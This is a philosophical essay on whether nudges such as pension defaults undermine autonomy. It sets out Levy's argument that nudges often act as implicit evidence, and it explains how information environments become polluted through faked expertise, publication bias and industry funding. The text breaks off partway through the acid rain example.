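# Nudges and Autonomy in Polluted Information Environments

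## What nudges, autonomy and epistemic pollution are

A nudge is a change to the setting in which people choose that predictably alters what they do or believe, without removing any options or significantly changing their incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in their book *Nudge* (2008), and governments soon took up the idea. Quigley (2013), in *Nudging for Health*, describes how the British Cabinet Office set up a Behavioural Insights Team, known as the nudge unit, and made public health one of its priorities. Many critics hold that nudges influence a person without engaging her capacity to respond to reasons, which they call bypassing, and therefore limit her autonomy, her capacity to govern herself. The philosopher Neil Levy (2022) disagrees. In *Bad Beliefs*, he argues that most nudges give people evidence, and that when the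 information around people is misleading, refusing to nudge them fails to respect them.

### The pension form

Suppose Ruth has started a new job and has a pension form to fill in. Her employer has printed 3 per cent in the box for her contribution. She can cross that out and write any other figure, including zero, but if she just signs, 3 per cent of her salary goes into the fund. That is too little for someone on her pay to retire on. The employer knows this and is thinking of printing 8 per cent instead, leaving the rest of the form unchanged.

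The printed figure is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Choice architecture is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the whole setting in which someone chooses, including the default and the order, wording and prominence of the options. Moving the default from 3 to 8 per cent would be a nudge, since Ruth could still easily choose 3 per cent, or nothing.

Real defaults of this kind have large effects. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite research by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea on American workplace savings plans, in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent once new staff were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. Part of that gap reflects timing. When employers also contribute, most employees eventually join under either rule, but they join much sooner under automatic enrolment.

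The literature has a few other stock examples. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria leads people to eat more of it. A doctor can describe a treatment by its survival rate or its mortality rate, and the wording affects what patients choose. Candidates near the top of a ballot gain a small advantage, and an official who controlled the order could exploit this.

Some of these influences are much stronger than others. Engelen and Nys (2019), in *Nudging and Autonomy*, put the average effect of cafeteria changes at 10 to 15 per cent of consumption. For organ donation, they report that 5 to 30 per cent of people are registered as potential donors where they have to opt in, and 90 per cent or more where they have to opt out. They reply to anyone alarmed by the opt-out figure that a nudge must be easy to resist, so an influence that people cannot easily resist is a shove, not a nudge. This definition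 defends nudges against the objection, but it leaves open whether the pension default, the most famous nudge, is one.

There is a second way in which a definition can prejudge the argument. Thaler and Sunstein's wording leaves open what goes on in the chooser's head. Engelen and Nys write into theirs that nudges work by tapping "a-rational psychological mechanisms", meaning habits of mind to which standards of rationality do not apply. Anyone who starts from there has already ruled against Levy on his main point. The looser wording is safer, even though it lets in some borderline cases. (Plain information is one of them. Sunstein often counts it as a nudge. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, leave it out, partly because it raises none of the worries that critics have about nudging.)

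### Libertarian paternalism

Libertarian paternalism is Thaler and Sunstein's name for steering people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to do otherwise. In their sense, a policy is paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off, and libertarian if it forbids nothing. On their view, people are not always better off with what they picked, because they would change some choices if they had complete information, unlimited powers of thought and no weakness of will.

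Thaler and Sunstein argue mainly that somebody has to design the setting anyway. A company cafeteria director who learns that the order of the dishes affects what people eat can arrange them to make customers better off, at random, or to make everyone as fat as possible, and few would urge either of the last two. Ruth's employer is in the same position, since some rule has to cover people who leave the box alone. The employer could refuse to process any form until the employee has written a figure herself, but Thaler and Sunstein count that as a design too, with its own effects. In one study it produced more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment. Their *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) adds that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so there may be no settled wish for a neutral designer to respect.

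Libertarian paternalism is a justification for some nudges, but not all. Quigley, following the philosopher Yashar Saghai, gives the example of organ donation, where the nudge usually benefits someone other than the person nudged. A supermarket also nudges when it puts its most profitable biscuits at eye level.

### Fast and slow thinking

Thaler and Sunstein offer two explanations for why a printed number has so much influence. Employees may give the default some legitimacy because they assume somebody thought about what suits most people. Or they may keep it out of inertia, since changing anything takes time and effort, and people put it off. Thaler and Sunstein suspect that inertia is the main reason defaults stick, but add that the choice between the explanations hardly matters for their purposes.

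An employer who only wants staff to save more need not care why they keep a default, but the argument about autonomy depends almost entirely on the reason. If Ruth leaves 8 per cent in the box because she supposes that somebody competent chose it, she has a reason, though perhaps a weak one. If she leaves it because crossing it out is a bother, her motive has nothing to do with how much she ought to save.

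Writers on nudging usually describe the difference with a theory of two kinds of thinking, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1, or Type 1, is fast, automatic and largely involuntary. It relies on rules of thumb, such as judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. System 2, or Type 2, is slow, deliberate and effortful. Ruth would need it to work out her income at seventy. On the common account, nudges work mainly through System 1. Schmidt and Engelen start from this theory but warn that it is controversial and probably too simple. They also note that many nudges engage both kinds of thinking. For example, a traffic-light label on a ready meal catches the shopper's eye and also shows whether the meal is high in salt.

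Fast responses can still be responses to reasons, so calling them unreasoning requires an argument. A driver who brakes at a red light does so without deliberating but has an excellent reason to brake. Quigley points out that mistakes can arise in either the fast or the slow system, so slow thinking does not guarantee good thinking. Levy's defence of nudges depends on distinguishing how fast a response is from whether it responds to reasons.

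### What the disputants mean by autonomy

People who argue about whether nudges threaten autonomy are often arguing about different things. Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues (2018), in *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging*, went through 33 articles, found 280 separate considerations about autonomy in them, and sorted these into three broad conceptions. Schmidt and Engelen separate four, and their division fits the pension case better:

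- Freedom of choice is a matter of which options a person has open to her.
- Rational agency is a matter of how she decides, and in particular whether she responds to reasons.
- Volitional autonomy is acting on values and aims that are truly her own.
- Non-domination is the absence of a certain kind of power. One party dominates another, on this view, if it holds power over her that neither she nor anyone acting for her can suitably control.

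Suppose the employer has printed the new form, and Ruth signs it without a second look. She has always meant to save properly but has never got round to it. Her freedom of choice is intact. Her savings now match her own aims, which they would not have done under the old form, so the nudge supports her volitional autonomy. It looks much worse by the standard of rational agency, at least if she signed out of inertia, because she did not weigh her options. Whether the employer dominates her depends on who sets the figure and whether the staff have any say in it, which the form does not show. The 8 per cent could come from an agreement with a union or from one manager whom nobody can overrule.

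Ruth's colleague Tom is paying off an expensive loan and would, if he thought about it, clear the debt first. He also signs the form without looking. He has the same options as Ruth, but the nudge has moved him away from his own aims. Thaler and Sunstein concede that automatic enrolment may leave people who are very short of cash worse off. They guess that the gains outweigh the losses, partly because most employees join such plans eventually and very few opt out after automatic enrolment. Joining under an opt-in rule takes some effort, so it is some evidence of what people want. Staying in after automatic enrolment is weaker evidence, since the inertia that made the default effective would also keep people like Tom enrolled.

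The philosopher David Enoch (2024), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks that something is missing even in Ruth's case, where the nudge gave her what she wanted. He distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over what happens in one's life, from non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. Ruth has both, since she could have crossed out the figure and the money goes where she believes it should. But an explanation of why she saves 8 per cent is a poor one if it leaves out her employer's choice of default. For Enoch, full autonomy requires that a person live by her commitments *because* she had the say. Ruth is like an archer who shoots skilfully but hits the bullseye by a fluke, and whose success falls short as an achievement because it did not come from skill. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and does not infer from this shortfall that the nudge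 is wrong.

Engelen and Nys had already objected to standards as strict as this. Someone may have a good reason to get up, such as a job interview, but actually get out of bed to stop the noise of the alarm clock. They see no loss of autonomy in that, and they think people outsource many decisions in similar ways. The comparison is a little unfair to Enoch, though, because a sleeper normally sets her own alarm, whereas Ruth had no part in setting the default. Engelen and Nys make a stronger point when they distinguish autonomy, the ability to set one's own ends, from what they call, after Kant, autocracy, the ability to achieve them. A smoker who wants to stop but cannot has autonomy without autocracy. In these terms, much of the debate over whether nudges help people reach their goals is about autocracy, and it presupposes that people already have those goals.

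Levy agrees with the critics that autonomy is important, although he could have played it down, since much of *Bad Beliefs* argues that people think badly when they think alone. He says that people usually know their own values better than outsiders do, and that they have a right to shape their own lives even when they make mistakes. He disputes the critics' claim that nudges typically interfere with autonomy.

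### Two kinds of evidence

First-order evidence bears directly on the question. The butler's fingerprints on the light switch are first-order evidence about who committed the murder. For Ruth, it would include her salary, her likely rent in old age and the fund's past returns.

Higher-order evidence concerns how reliable the first-order evidence is, or what others who have assessed it conclude. Levy borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill equally. One calculates in her head that each owes $43, while another, just as good at sums, gets $45. The disagreement gives both a reason to be less confident, because at least one has made a mistake, though it doesn't show them where the mistake is. People can also rely on higher-order evidence when they have no first-order evidence. If Ruth knows nothing about pensions and a colleague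 who used to be an actuary tells her that 8 per cent is sensible, she has learned something about which figure to choose without learning the facts that make it a good one.

### Epistemic pollution

To use higher-order evidence, people need to tell whose opinion to trust, so they look for signs such as qualifications, a good track record and agreement among experts. Epistemic pollution is Levy's term for features of the shared information environment that make such signs misleading or untrustworthy. Suppose Ruth searches online for advice and finds a professional-looking comparison site with a badge reading "independent", but a fund manager pays for both the site and the badge. Although she reads carefully and checks for the right things, she ends up worse informed than before. Levy compares such a person with a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist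 office. The tourist reasons well, but from false information. Pollution does further damage once people know about it, because they begin to doubt genuine badges too.

Other philosophers have taken up the metaphor. In a 2026 talk at the University of Glasgow's *Information Integrity Insights Sessions*, Adam Carter said that social media, online news and large language models have widened access to knowledge but also degraded the environments in which people look for it.

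Levy's remedy is epistemic engineering, which means managing the information environment so that its cues lead people to better beliefs. He proposes, for example, that the media give a view roughly the prominence it has among experts. Philosophers call this a doxastic nudge, a nudge aimed at what people believe and not directly at what they do. Critics could object that the proposal is epistemic paternalism, the practice of interfering with people's inquiry or access to information, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

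### The questions in dispute

Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) observes that both sides of the older debate over whether nudges limit autonomy assumed that nudges bypass reasoning, and it rejects that assumption. Opponents objected to nudges for this reason, while proponents replied that such bypassing happens all the time and might as well do some good.

It therefore matters whether a nudge can be evidence. Levy holds that most nudges are implicit testimony, meaning recommendations that people convey by how they present something rather than by stating them, and that it is rational to give recommendations some weight. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) find the idea of a cleaner information environment attractive at first sight but do not accept Levy's grounds for it, maintaining that uncritical deference to authority is still irrational.

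Withholding information may itself do harm. Ruth's employer might leave the old form unchanged out of respect for her independence, and not tell her how little 3 per cent will buy. If Levy is right about defaults, Ruth will read the old figure as a recommendation too, and her employer will have known it was a bad one.

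## How nudges are said to bypass reasoning

Ruth and Tom both signed a pension form on which their employer had printed 8 per cent. Critics who say that the employer bypassed their reasoning rely on an argument like this:

1. A choice is autonomous only to the extent that reasons guide it.
2. Nudges work through features of the setting that are not reasons for choosing one option over another.
3. So a choice is not autonomous to the extent that a nudge produced it.

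The words "to the extent that" matter because a nudge rarely explains a choice completely. The word "reason" can mean either a consideration that actually counts in favour of an option or one that the chooser would accept as counting in its favour. The printed figure might be a reason in the first sense, if somebody competent chose it, even though Ruth would deny that it had persuaded her.

Defenders of nudges respond to the argument in different ways. Levy denies the second premise, that nudges work through features that are not reasons. Engelen and Nys think critics set the standard in the first premise too high. Thaler and Sunstein, as Levy reads them, more or less accept the conclusion but reply that people's choices would be no more autonomous without the nudge.

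### Four versions of the objection

Engelen and Nys credit the philosopher Luc Bovens with being the first to raise the worry. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. People buying a new car are prone to add an expensive radio, but they would never consider paying so much for the same radio if the dealer offered it a day later. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio at the dealer's or by deciding that it must be worth having the next day too. Bovens infers that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with. For him, people act autonomously when they follow principles they can underwrite and are moved by a feature of the action that they themselves think makes it desirable. A dish's place at the front of the queue is not such a feature, since hardly anyone thinks it makes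 the dish better.

Bovens adds that nudges of this kind "typically work better in the dark". One of his main examples is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks employees to commit part of next year's pay rise to their pension. It works because people find it harder to give up money they already have, and easier to be strong-willed about the future than about today. Bovens thinks fewer people might sign up if the employer explained this. Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, agrees that openness makes most nudges somewhat less effective but warns against exaggerating the effect.

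Bovens also sorts nudges by the failing they correct, and his first category, ignorance, poses a problem for his argument. He says that when people are ignorant, a government may set a pension default for the same reason that a doctor recommends a treatment. But a patient who follows her doctor's recommendation has a reason for doing so, and she would happily underwrite the principle of listening to doctors. At least some defaults may therefore pass his test.

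The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) define autonomy as how much control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. They compare an employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan with one who designs a plan around the known limits of employees' decision-making to raise contributions. The first employer has mainly given employees a new option. Under the second employer's plan, what employees do reflects the designer's tactics as well as their own evaluation of the alternatives. Collins (2018) quotes the main passages of Hausman and Welch's essay in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*

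Hausman and Welch think that shaping choices in this way can be more insidious than open constraint. If a government used subliminal messages on television to get people to brush their teeth, viewers would not be choosing to brush in the way that drivers choose to wear a seat belt when the law requires it. The drivers still make a choice, though from a limited set of options. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion. That conclusion applies only to influences that attempt to undermine such control, and a figure printed in plain view on a form is very different from a subliminal message.

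Their objection also depends on the nudger's aim. They admit that rational persuasion often succeeds because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but they see a huge difference between offering someone facts and valid arguments and taking advantage of her inattention to replace her judgement with the nudger's. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), adds that paternalistic nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the same processes that create those flaws.

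Martin Wilkinson (2013) describes manipulation as influence that "subverts and insults a person's autonomous decision making" (quoted in Engelen and Nys). An influence can subvert a decision without anyone intending it, but an insult has to come from somebody, so autonomy here seems to include a claim to have other people respect one's authority over one's own decisions. Wilkinson does not conclude that nudges always violate autonomy, and he allows that people may consent to manipulation.

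Till Grüne-Yanoff's version (2012) is about power. Schmidt, in *Power to nudge* (2017), counts him among the critics who think nudges are harder to notice than taxes and mandates, and therefore harder for citizens to control, individually and democratically. On this view, a government with far-reaching power to nudge would hold more uncontrolled power over its citizens. This objection treats autonomy as non-domination and needs neither of the argument's premises, because a government could dominate people even with nudges that gave them excellent reasons.

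Two changes to the pension example show how much these versions differ. Suppose first that the 8 per cent is a printer's error and nobody meant to influence anyone. Ruth's signature still falls just as far short of Bovens's standard. Hausman and Welch would object less, because nobody has imposed a judgement on her, and Wilkinson and Grüne-Yanoff would have nobody to complain about. Now suppose that Ruth asks the payroll office to print 8 per cent because she knows she won't change it. Bovens discusses a similar case, in which a dieter puts the carrots at the front of her own fridge. He says that she arranged the fridge autonomously but that picking the carrots is still not an autonomous action, although he finds little to object to in it. The other critics would have no objection in such a case.

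### Doris and the ballot paper

Levy illustrates the bypassing view with *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), in which the philosopher John Doris holds that people exercise agency when their actions express their values. On Doris's account, any cause of someone's behaviour, whether or not it is a deliberate nudge, defeats her agency if she would not have recognised it as a reason for behaving that way, had she been aware of it at the time.

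His main example is the small advantage candidates gain from being listed first on the ballot. Officials usually list candidates alphabetically or by lot, so position has nothing to do with a candidate's merit. A voter who chose Adams over Young might discover that she would have chosen Young if the order had been reversed. She would be unlikely to count being listed first as one of Adams's merits. The cause of her vote therefore fails the test, and on Doris's view the vote was not an exercise of her agency.

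An extreme case is the Australian donkey vote. Voting in Australia is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, so donkey voters number them from top to bottom. Levy cites an estimate that such votes make up 0.7 per cent of the total, enough to decide some seats. A few of these voters could explain that they numbered downwards because it was easy or to protest against compulsory voting, but they would not be claiming that the first candidate deserved to win.

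Doris tests whether behaviour responds to reasons by asking what an untrained person would say about her own reasons. Levy replies that responsiveness to reasons is a fact about how a mental process works, and he sees no grounds for thinking that untrained people can judge it reliably. Suppose a customer distrusts a salesman because his smile arrives a fraction too late, and late smiles really are a sign of faking. If told what caused her distrust, she might well say that the timing of a smile is no reason to distrust anybody. She would be wrong, because her distrust was responding to good evidence.

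Levy also suspects that the test would fail by its own standard. When people judge whether something is a reason, their judgement depends on processes that respond to considerations they would not recognise as reasons. If that disqualifies a vote, it should also disqualify people's judgements about whether what influenced the vote was a reason. Levy suggests that Doris could fall back on saying that agency is just the conscious expression of values that people consciously hold. Doris would then need to explain why agency in this sense is so valuable, given that it does not ensure that reasons control what people do.

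This reply also counts against Bovens, who relies on a similar test when he asks what the car buyer can underwrite once she knows why she wanted the radio. But the reply is limited, because people can be mistaken about their reasons in general and still be right about ballot order, particularly when officials have drawn the order by lot. Levy agrees that being first is not a good reason to vote for someone, but he claims that the mechanism behind the voter's response is a reasoning mechanism. He defines this as a mechanism whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons, and it remains one even when it misfires. He thinks that the voter's mind treats a place at the top as a recommendation, and recommendations are often worth following.

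A critic may answer that a sound mechanism does the voter no good if it misfires. Levy accepts that her autonomy suffers, but he says that bad reasons subvert autonomy as lies do, without bypassing reasoning. If he is right, the objection applies only to nudges that give people bad reasons.

### Fast reasoning, nudges and bumps

Levy's argument works only if fast, unreflective processes can respond to reasons, and he cites several experiments in which slow reflection did worse. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found that people predicted basketball results less accurately when they thought about their reasons than when they judged intuitively. In a study by Wilson and Schooler (1991), thinking about reasons made people's ratings of jams less like those of experts. Johnson and Raab (2003) found that expert handball players chose worse moves when they had more time to reflect. Levy also mentions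 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, who claimed that unconscious thought produces better decisions than either reflection or immediate judgement when there are many factors to weigh. Several later studies found no advantage over immediate judgement, but Levy's argument does not depend on Dijksterhuis's claim.

These results do not carry over easily to the pension form. A handball player has seen thousands of attacks and learned immediately how each ended, but Ruth will choose a contribution rate only a few times in her life and find out decades later whether it was a good one.

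The philosopher Victor Kumar (2016) agrees that some fast processes are intelligent, and on that basis he divides changes to choice architecture into nudges and "bumps". As Levy reports the distinction, nudges exploit heuristics and biases and bypass reasoning, while bumps work through sophisticated unconscious learning that is sensitive to statistical regularities, and so engage a person's capacity to reason. A default that people keep only out of inertia would be a nudge on this division, and the bypassing objection would still apply to it.

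The contrast depends largely on flexibility. Many simple mental mechanisms take in only a narrow range of information and ignore everything else the person knows. Two equal lines in an optical illusion, for example, still look unequal after someone has measured them. Levy agrees that Kumar has found a real difference but denies that it matters morally, for two reasons. The first is that no nudge engages just one mechanism. When Ruth sees the figure on the form, her other beliefs can affect what she does about it. Levy notes that ballot order has much stronger effects on voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people with good reason to ignore ballot order generally do.

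His second reason is that slow thinking can be just as resistant to correction. Most people cannot refute a moderately skilled climate sceptic. They may find no fault in the argument, and it may still seem persuasive, even though they know its conclusion is false. Nobody infers from this that arguments bypass reasoning. This seems right, and it removes one popular reason for treating nudges as a special case. The claim about several mechanisms working together is weaker, because information that could correct a response does not always do so, as when Tom signed the form knowing about his loan.

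### Whether being able to resist is enough

In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) accepts that nudges work largely without deliberation, but argues that they can still leave people free to choose. On this account, one party nudges another when it makes her more likely to do something, mainly by triggering "shallow" cognitive processes, while preserving her options and leaving her easily able to do otherwise. Shallow processes are fast, take little mental effort and do not involve full deliberation. Some involve no deliberation, as when a customer reaches for the dish at eye level. Others involve a little, as when a student learns that 81 per cent of Montana's college students have four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week and drinks less without thinking very hard about it.

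On Saghai's account, an influence is easy to resist if a person who did not want to go along with it could oppose it without effort. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop the response it has triggered. The influence must not undermine these abilities or reach her when she is already tired, hurried, stressed or distracted. For public policy, Saghai applies the standard to the average person in the group.

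He uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that relies on the same techniques but is hard to resist. One example is a television advertisement for a drug in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. In another example, an experimenter falsely convinced people that they had liked or loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Afterwards they reported liking it more and were willing to pay more for it.

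The pension form is hard to classify. Saghai says people notice an influence mostly when it conflicts with their strong and settled preferences, goals or beliefs. Someone who has none that bear on the matter cannot want to resist, so his criterion does not apply to her. He therefore concluded at first that influences which shape preferences from scratch are not nudges. After Welch objected, Saghai conceded in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013) that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. A default probably has the most effect on new employees who have never thought about pensions, and they may well see it on a busy first day, in a pile of other forms.

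Even a nudge that clearly meets the definition may not leave a choice fully autonomous, and Saghai does not claim otherwise. He defines freedom of choice separately from autonomy, partly because people disagree about what autonomy is and partly because autonomy may have further requirements, such as that the choice be authentic. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin objected to him that having a capacity is different from exercising it. Saghai's best answer is that people often control themselves without knowing it. A cyclist riding on autopilot suddenly notices a problem in the road because part of her mind was checking for trouble all along. Similarly, someone who accepts a default may be exercising a kind of control if her mind would have alerted her had the default conflicted with her aims.

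This describes Ruth quite well, but not Tom. He could have crossed out the figure as easily as she could, but he didn't notice that the default conflicted with his aims. If autonomy were only the ability to resist, the two would be equally autonomous, which is hard to believe. The ability to resist a nudge protects people who know what they want and remember it at the right moment.

In *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer questions the purpose of Saghai's definition. Since Saghai allows that hard-to-resist influences are sometimes permissible, it is unclear how far his distinction helps to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Saghai answers that the degree of control is one consideration among others, and that it matters more for some choices than others. He thinks many everyday choices that affect health need no special protection, but that some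 decisions about reproduction or the end of life are so central to a person's life that even an easily resisted nudge may be too much.

### Engelen and Nys on where to set the standard

Engelen and Nys ask critics for a definition of autonomy that excludes nudged choices but includes ordinary ones. If people are autonomous only when they have reflected on everything that moves them, then their choices of partner, job or hobby may not be autonomous either, and the objection is not specific to nudges. Schubert objects to individual critics on similar grounds. He says people seldom know the deeper sources of their motives, so they rarely have the control that Hausman and Welch describe. He also says Bovens's version of the criticism assumes agreement on which considerations are proper reasons, but theories of rationality disagree about this.

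Engelen and Nys look for where a nudge might do damage by imagining how different customers would respond to a cafeteria that makes its vegetarian dishes more prominent. A committed vegetarian who would have chosen vegetables anyway loses nothing, and one who would otherwise have given in to the meat gets some help sticking to her own aims. Committed meat eaters will mostly ignore the display, and Engelen and Nys think it is highly unlikely to change what they choose, because nudges are by definition easy to resist.

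Engelen and Nys take the undecided customers more seriously. They think the critics' crucial point is that the display may help weak-willed vegetarians at the expense of people who had no settled preference and acquire one from the cafeteria. They reply that an undecided person's choice was going to depend on the layout anyway. She also has commitments deeper than a preference for one dish, and may care about animals, her health, or the friends she is eating with. These commitments set what Engelen and Nys call the perimeters of her autonomy. Supermarkets steer vegetarians all the time, for example, but seldom get them to buy lamb chops. Any choice within those perimeters can be autonomous, even if something other than reasoning decided it.

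Ruth's 8 per cent falls within her perimeters, but Tom's arguably falls outside his, since he wants to clear his debt. The account therefore distinguishes the two cases correctly, which resistibility alone does not. Its weakness is that it allows a wide range of choices. Ruth's commitments are also compatible with saving 6 per cent or 12, and over a working life the difference is a great deal of money. All these figures would fall within her perimeters, whether she or her employer settled on one. Engelen and Nys see that a manipulator could exploit this leeway, as supermarkets do, but they treat that as a problem of manipulation that should not generally be understood in terms of autonomy. This will not satisfy Wilkinson, who thinks that manipulation is wrong mainly because it violates autonomy.

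Engelen and Nys also consider a customer who finds a vegetarian dish on her tray and concludes that she likes vegetarian food. A critic could say that the nudge has changed her mind without her noticing. Engelen and Nys borrow a test from the philosopher John Christman, which asks whether she would feel alienated from her new preference if she learned where it came from. This test is less demanding than Doris's, since a voter who denies that ballot order is a reason to choose a candidate might still be content with her vote. They expect that most nudged people would accept their new preferences, as shoppers do when they know that supermarkets influence them. This prediction may hold less well for defaults than for cafeterias, since participants in experiments by Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder, in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, expected a default to violate their autonomy.

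Engelen and Nys set aside the question of what living among nudges for years might do to people. Bovens fears that it could make them less able to take responsibility for their own welfare, an effect he calls infantilisation. He does not claim to know whether this happens, and points out that it would be difficult to study. If citizens under paternalistic governments turned out to be less responsible, their lack of responsibility might have led to the policies rather than the reverse. Schubert thinks that nudges rarely threaten autonomy, but he considers the long-term danger the real one, because people form their characters partly by making choices and well-designed surroundings may make life too convenient for that.

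### Whether influence is inevitable

The usual defence of nudging, which Thaler and Sunstein illustrated with a cafeteria, is that somebody has to arrange the options anyway. Sunstein (2024) adds that even the numbering of television stations influences viewers, who favour low numbers over high ones although changing channel takes almost no effort. Quigley makes the same case about health, and argues that settings which arise by chance or from private interests deserve no moral priority over those the state designs. She describes an agreement by three major British supermarkets to stop displaying alcohol at the front of their shops, which replaced one arrangement of products with another.

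The defence is right that some choice architecture is unavoidable, since the pension box has to contain a figure or be blank. That does not mean anyone has to fill the box with the aim of steering people. Schubert makes this point and suggests that an organisation can often replace a default with a requirement to choose. Such a requirement favours no particular figure. In *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* (2013), Hansen and Jespersen argue that policymakers who intervene intentionally take on responsibilities they would not have if the same influence had arisen by accident. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but they think that calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another, even when the choice would otherwise have been just as badly distorted.

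Kumar raises two objections, both of which Levy discusses. The first is that a nudge may add a new influence, so people would not always have been nudged anyway. The second is that protecting autonomy is not simply a matter of minimising the total interference with it. Manipulating someone on purpose is morally different from leaving her to influences that nobody intended, even if the effect on her choice is the same.

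Levy replies to the first objection that the influences need not be of the same kind. Without the nudge, some other feature of the setting would plausibly have guided the person just as much. This is true of the pension form, where 3 per cent was already influencing people before 8 per cent replaced it, but not of Hausman and Welch's subliminal message about brushing teeth, which would add a strong influence where there had been at most weak ones. They conclude that in such a case the nudge threatens people's ability to choose well more than their ordinary foibles do. Whether a nudge replaces an influence or adds one needs to be checked case by case.

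Levy answers the second objection by appealing to what autonomy is. If autonomous people govern themselves in the light of reasons, anything that bypasses their reasoning makes them less autonomous, whether or not anyone planned it. People can lack autonomy because others govern them or because they fail to govern themselves. An employee who retires poor because a clerk carelessly typed a 3 has governed her own life no better than one whose employer chose the figure.

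That is a good reply to anyone who shares Bovens's conception of autonomy, and it explains why leaving the old form alone does not respect Ruth's autonomy. It is a much weaker reply to Wilkinson and Grüne-Yanoff, because an employer can both insult Ruth and hold power over her, even with a figure that serves her well. An accident can do neither, though it can deprive her of control over her savings.

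## How information environments become polluted

Critics of the 8 per cent default would rather Ruth worked out her own figure. She would need to know about investment returns, inflation, tax and how long she is likely to live. She would have to get nearly all of this information from other people, so her figure would be only as reliable as the sources she trusted.

Levy spends two chapters of *Bad Beliefs* on this kind of dependence, using examples from public controversies rather than pensions. He calls a belief bad if it conflicts with the view of the relevant authorities, even though the public can easily find the evidence for that view or learn that the authorities hold it. His main example is denying that humans are changing the climate. Levy thinks a bad belief is usually still a reasonable response to what the believer has seen and heard.

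### Signs of expertise and how people fake them

Someone who can't judge a question herself can still try to judge the people who answer it. Levy takes five signs of a reliable expert from philosophers such as Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson: good credentials, a record of being right, agreement with most of her peers, intellectual honesty, and the ability to answer her opponents' arguments. These philosophers mostly think ordinary people can use the signs well enough. Levy thinks this is far too optimistic, because so many people have an interest in faking the signs.

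Credentials are easy to imitate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", which copied the format of the IPCC's reports down to the section headings. A small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people thought they were hearing the view of the whole profession, although the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics was far more favourable. Levy accepts that the doctors were entitled to form a college, but they polluted the information environment by letting people believe that it spoke for paediatricians in general.

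Predatory journals publish poor research for a fee, and drug companies once worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Even academics cannot always tell which journals are sound. The librarian Jeffrey Beall kept an influential list of publishers he considered predatory. His decision to add the publisher Frontiers was controversial, and Levy, who has written for its journals, thinks they are mostly legitimate. Respectable institutions also inflate credentials, because universities attract more money and students when their staff look distinguished. One Malaysian university, for example, urged its academics to cite one another.

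A track record is useful only if outsiders can check it. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had supported the invasion of Iraq, wrote after five weeks of fruitless searching that "we will have a credibility problem" if nobody found weapons of mass destruction within five months. Five months later, anybody could check whether any had been found. Experts seldom make predictions that are so easy to check. A layperson who wants to compare climate forecasts with actual temperatures has to trust the scientists who keep the records, and sceptics accuse those scientists of altering them.

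Skill in argument can also mislead an audience. Scientists who debate creationists sometimes face the "Gish gallop", in which a speaker raises so many objections so quickly that an opponent can answer only a few. The audience may well conclude that the creationist won.

That leaves honesty and consensus, where each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2009 hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and bloggers claimed that the emails proved fraud. Three inquiries found no scientific misconduct, but people who distrusted the researchers distrusted the inquiries too. Scientists would also agree with one another if universities refused doctorates to dissenters. When the biologist Michael Behe defended intelligent design, his department posted a notice disowning it. His colleagues might have done this because his case was weak or because scientists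 side with one another against dissenters. The notice does not help an outsider choose between these explanations, though they may not be equally likely.

### Pollution without deceit

In a summary of the book, Levy says that people manufacture misleading evidence inadvertently as well as deliberately. Publication bias is an example. Journals prefer positive findings, such as evidence that a drug works, so researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Some repeat an experiment until it gives the result they hoped for. A doctor who reads every published trial of a new drug may therefore overestimate its benefits, even if each trial reports its results accurately.

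Industry funding can mislead people in a similar way. Tobacco companies spent millions on university research, much of it sound, into other causes of cancer, such as genes and indoor pollution. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) mentions Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. A tobacco industry committee supported his work because it gave the companies something else to blame. The funding also produced genuine experts who were friendly to the industry and could testify for it.

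Journalists add to the problem when they give two sides equal time regardless of the evidence. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the tobacco industry used this rule to demand coverage of research that suited it.

Levy takes his most striking case from the same book. In 1974 a paper in the journal *Science* showed that acid rain was a serious problem across large areas of the United States. The National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated and agreed. President Carter's administration moved to regulate the power stations largely responsible but left the details to Reagan's administration, and the plans stalled under Reagan.

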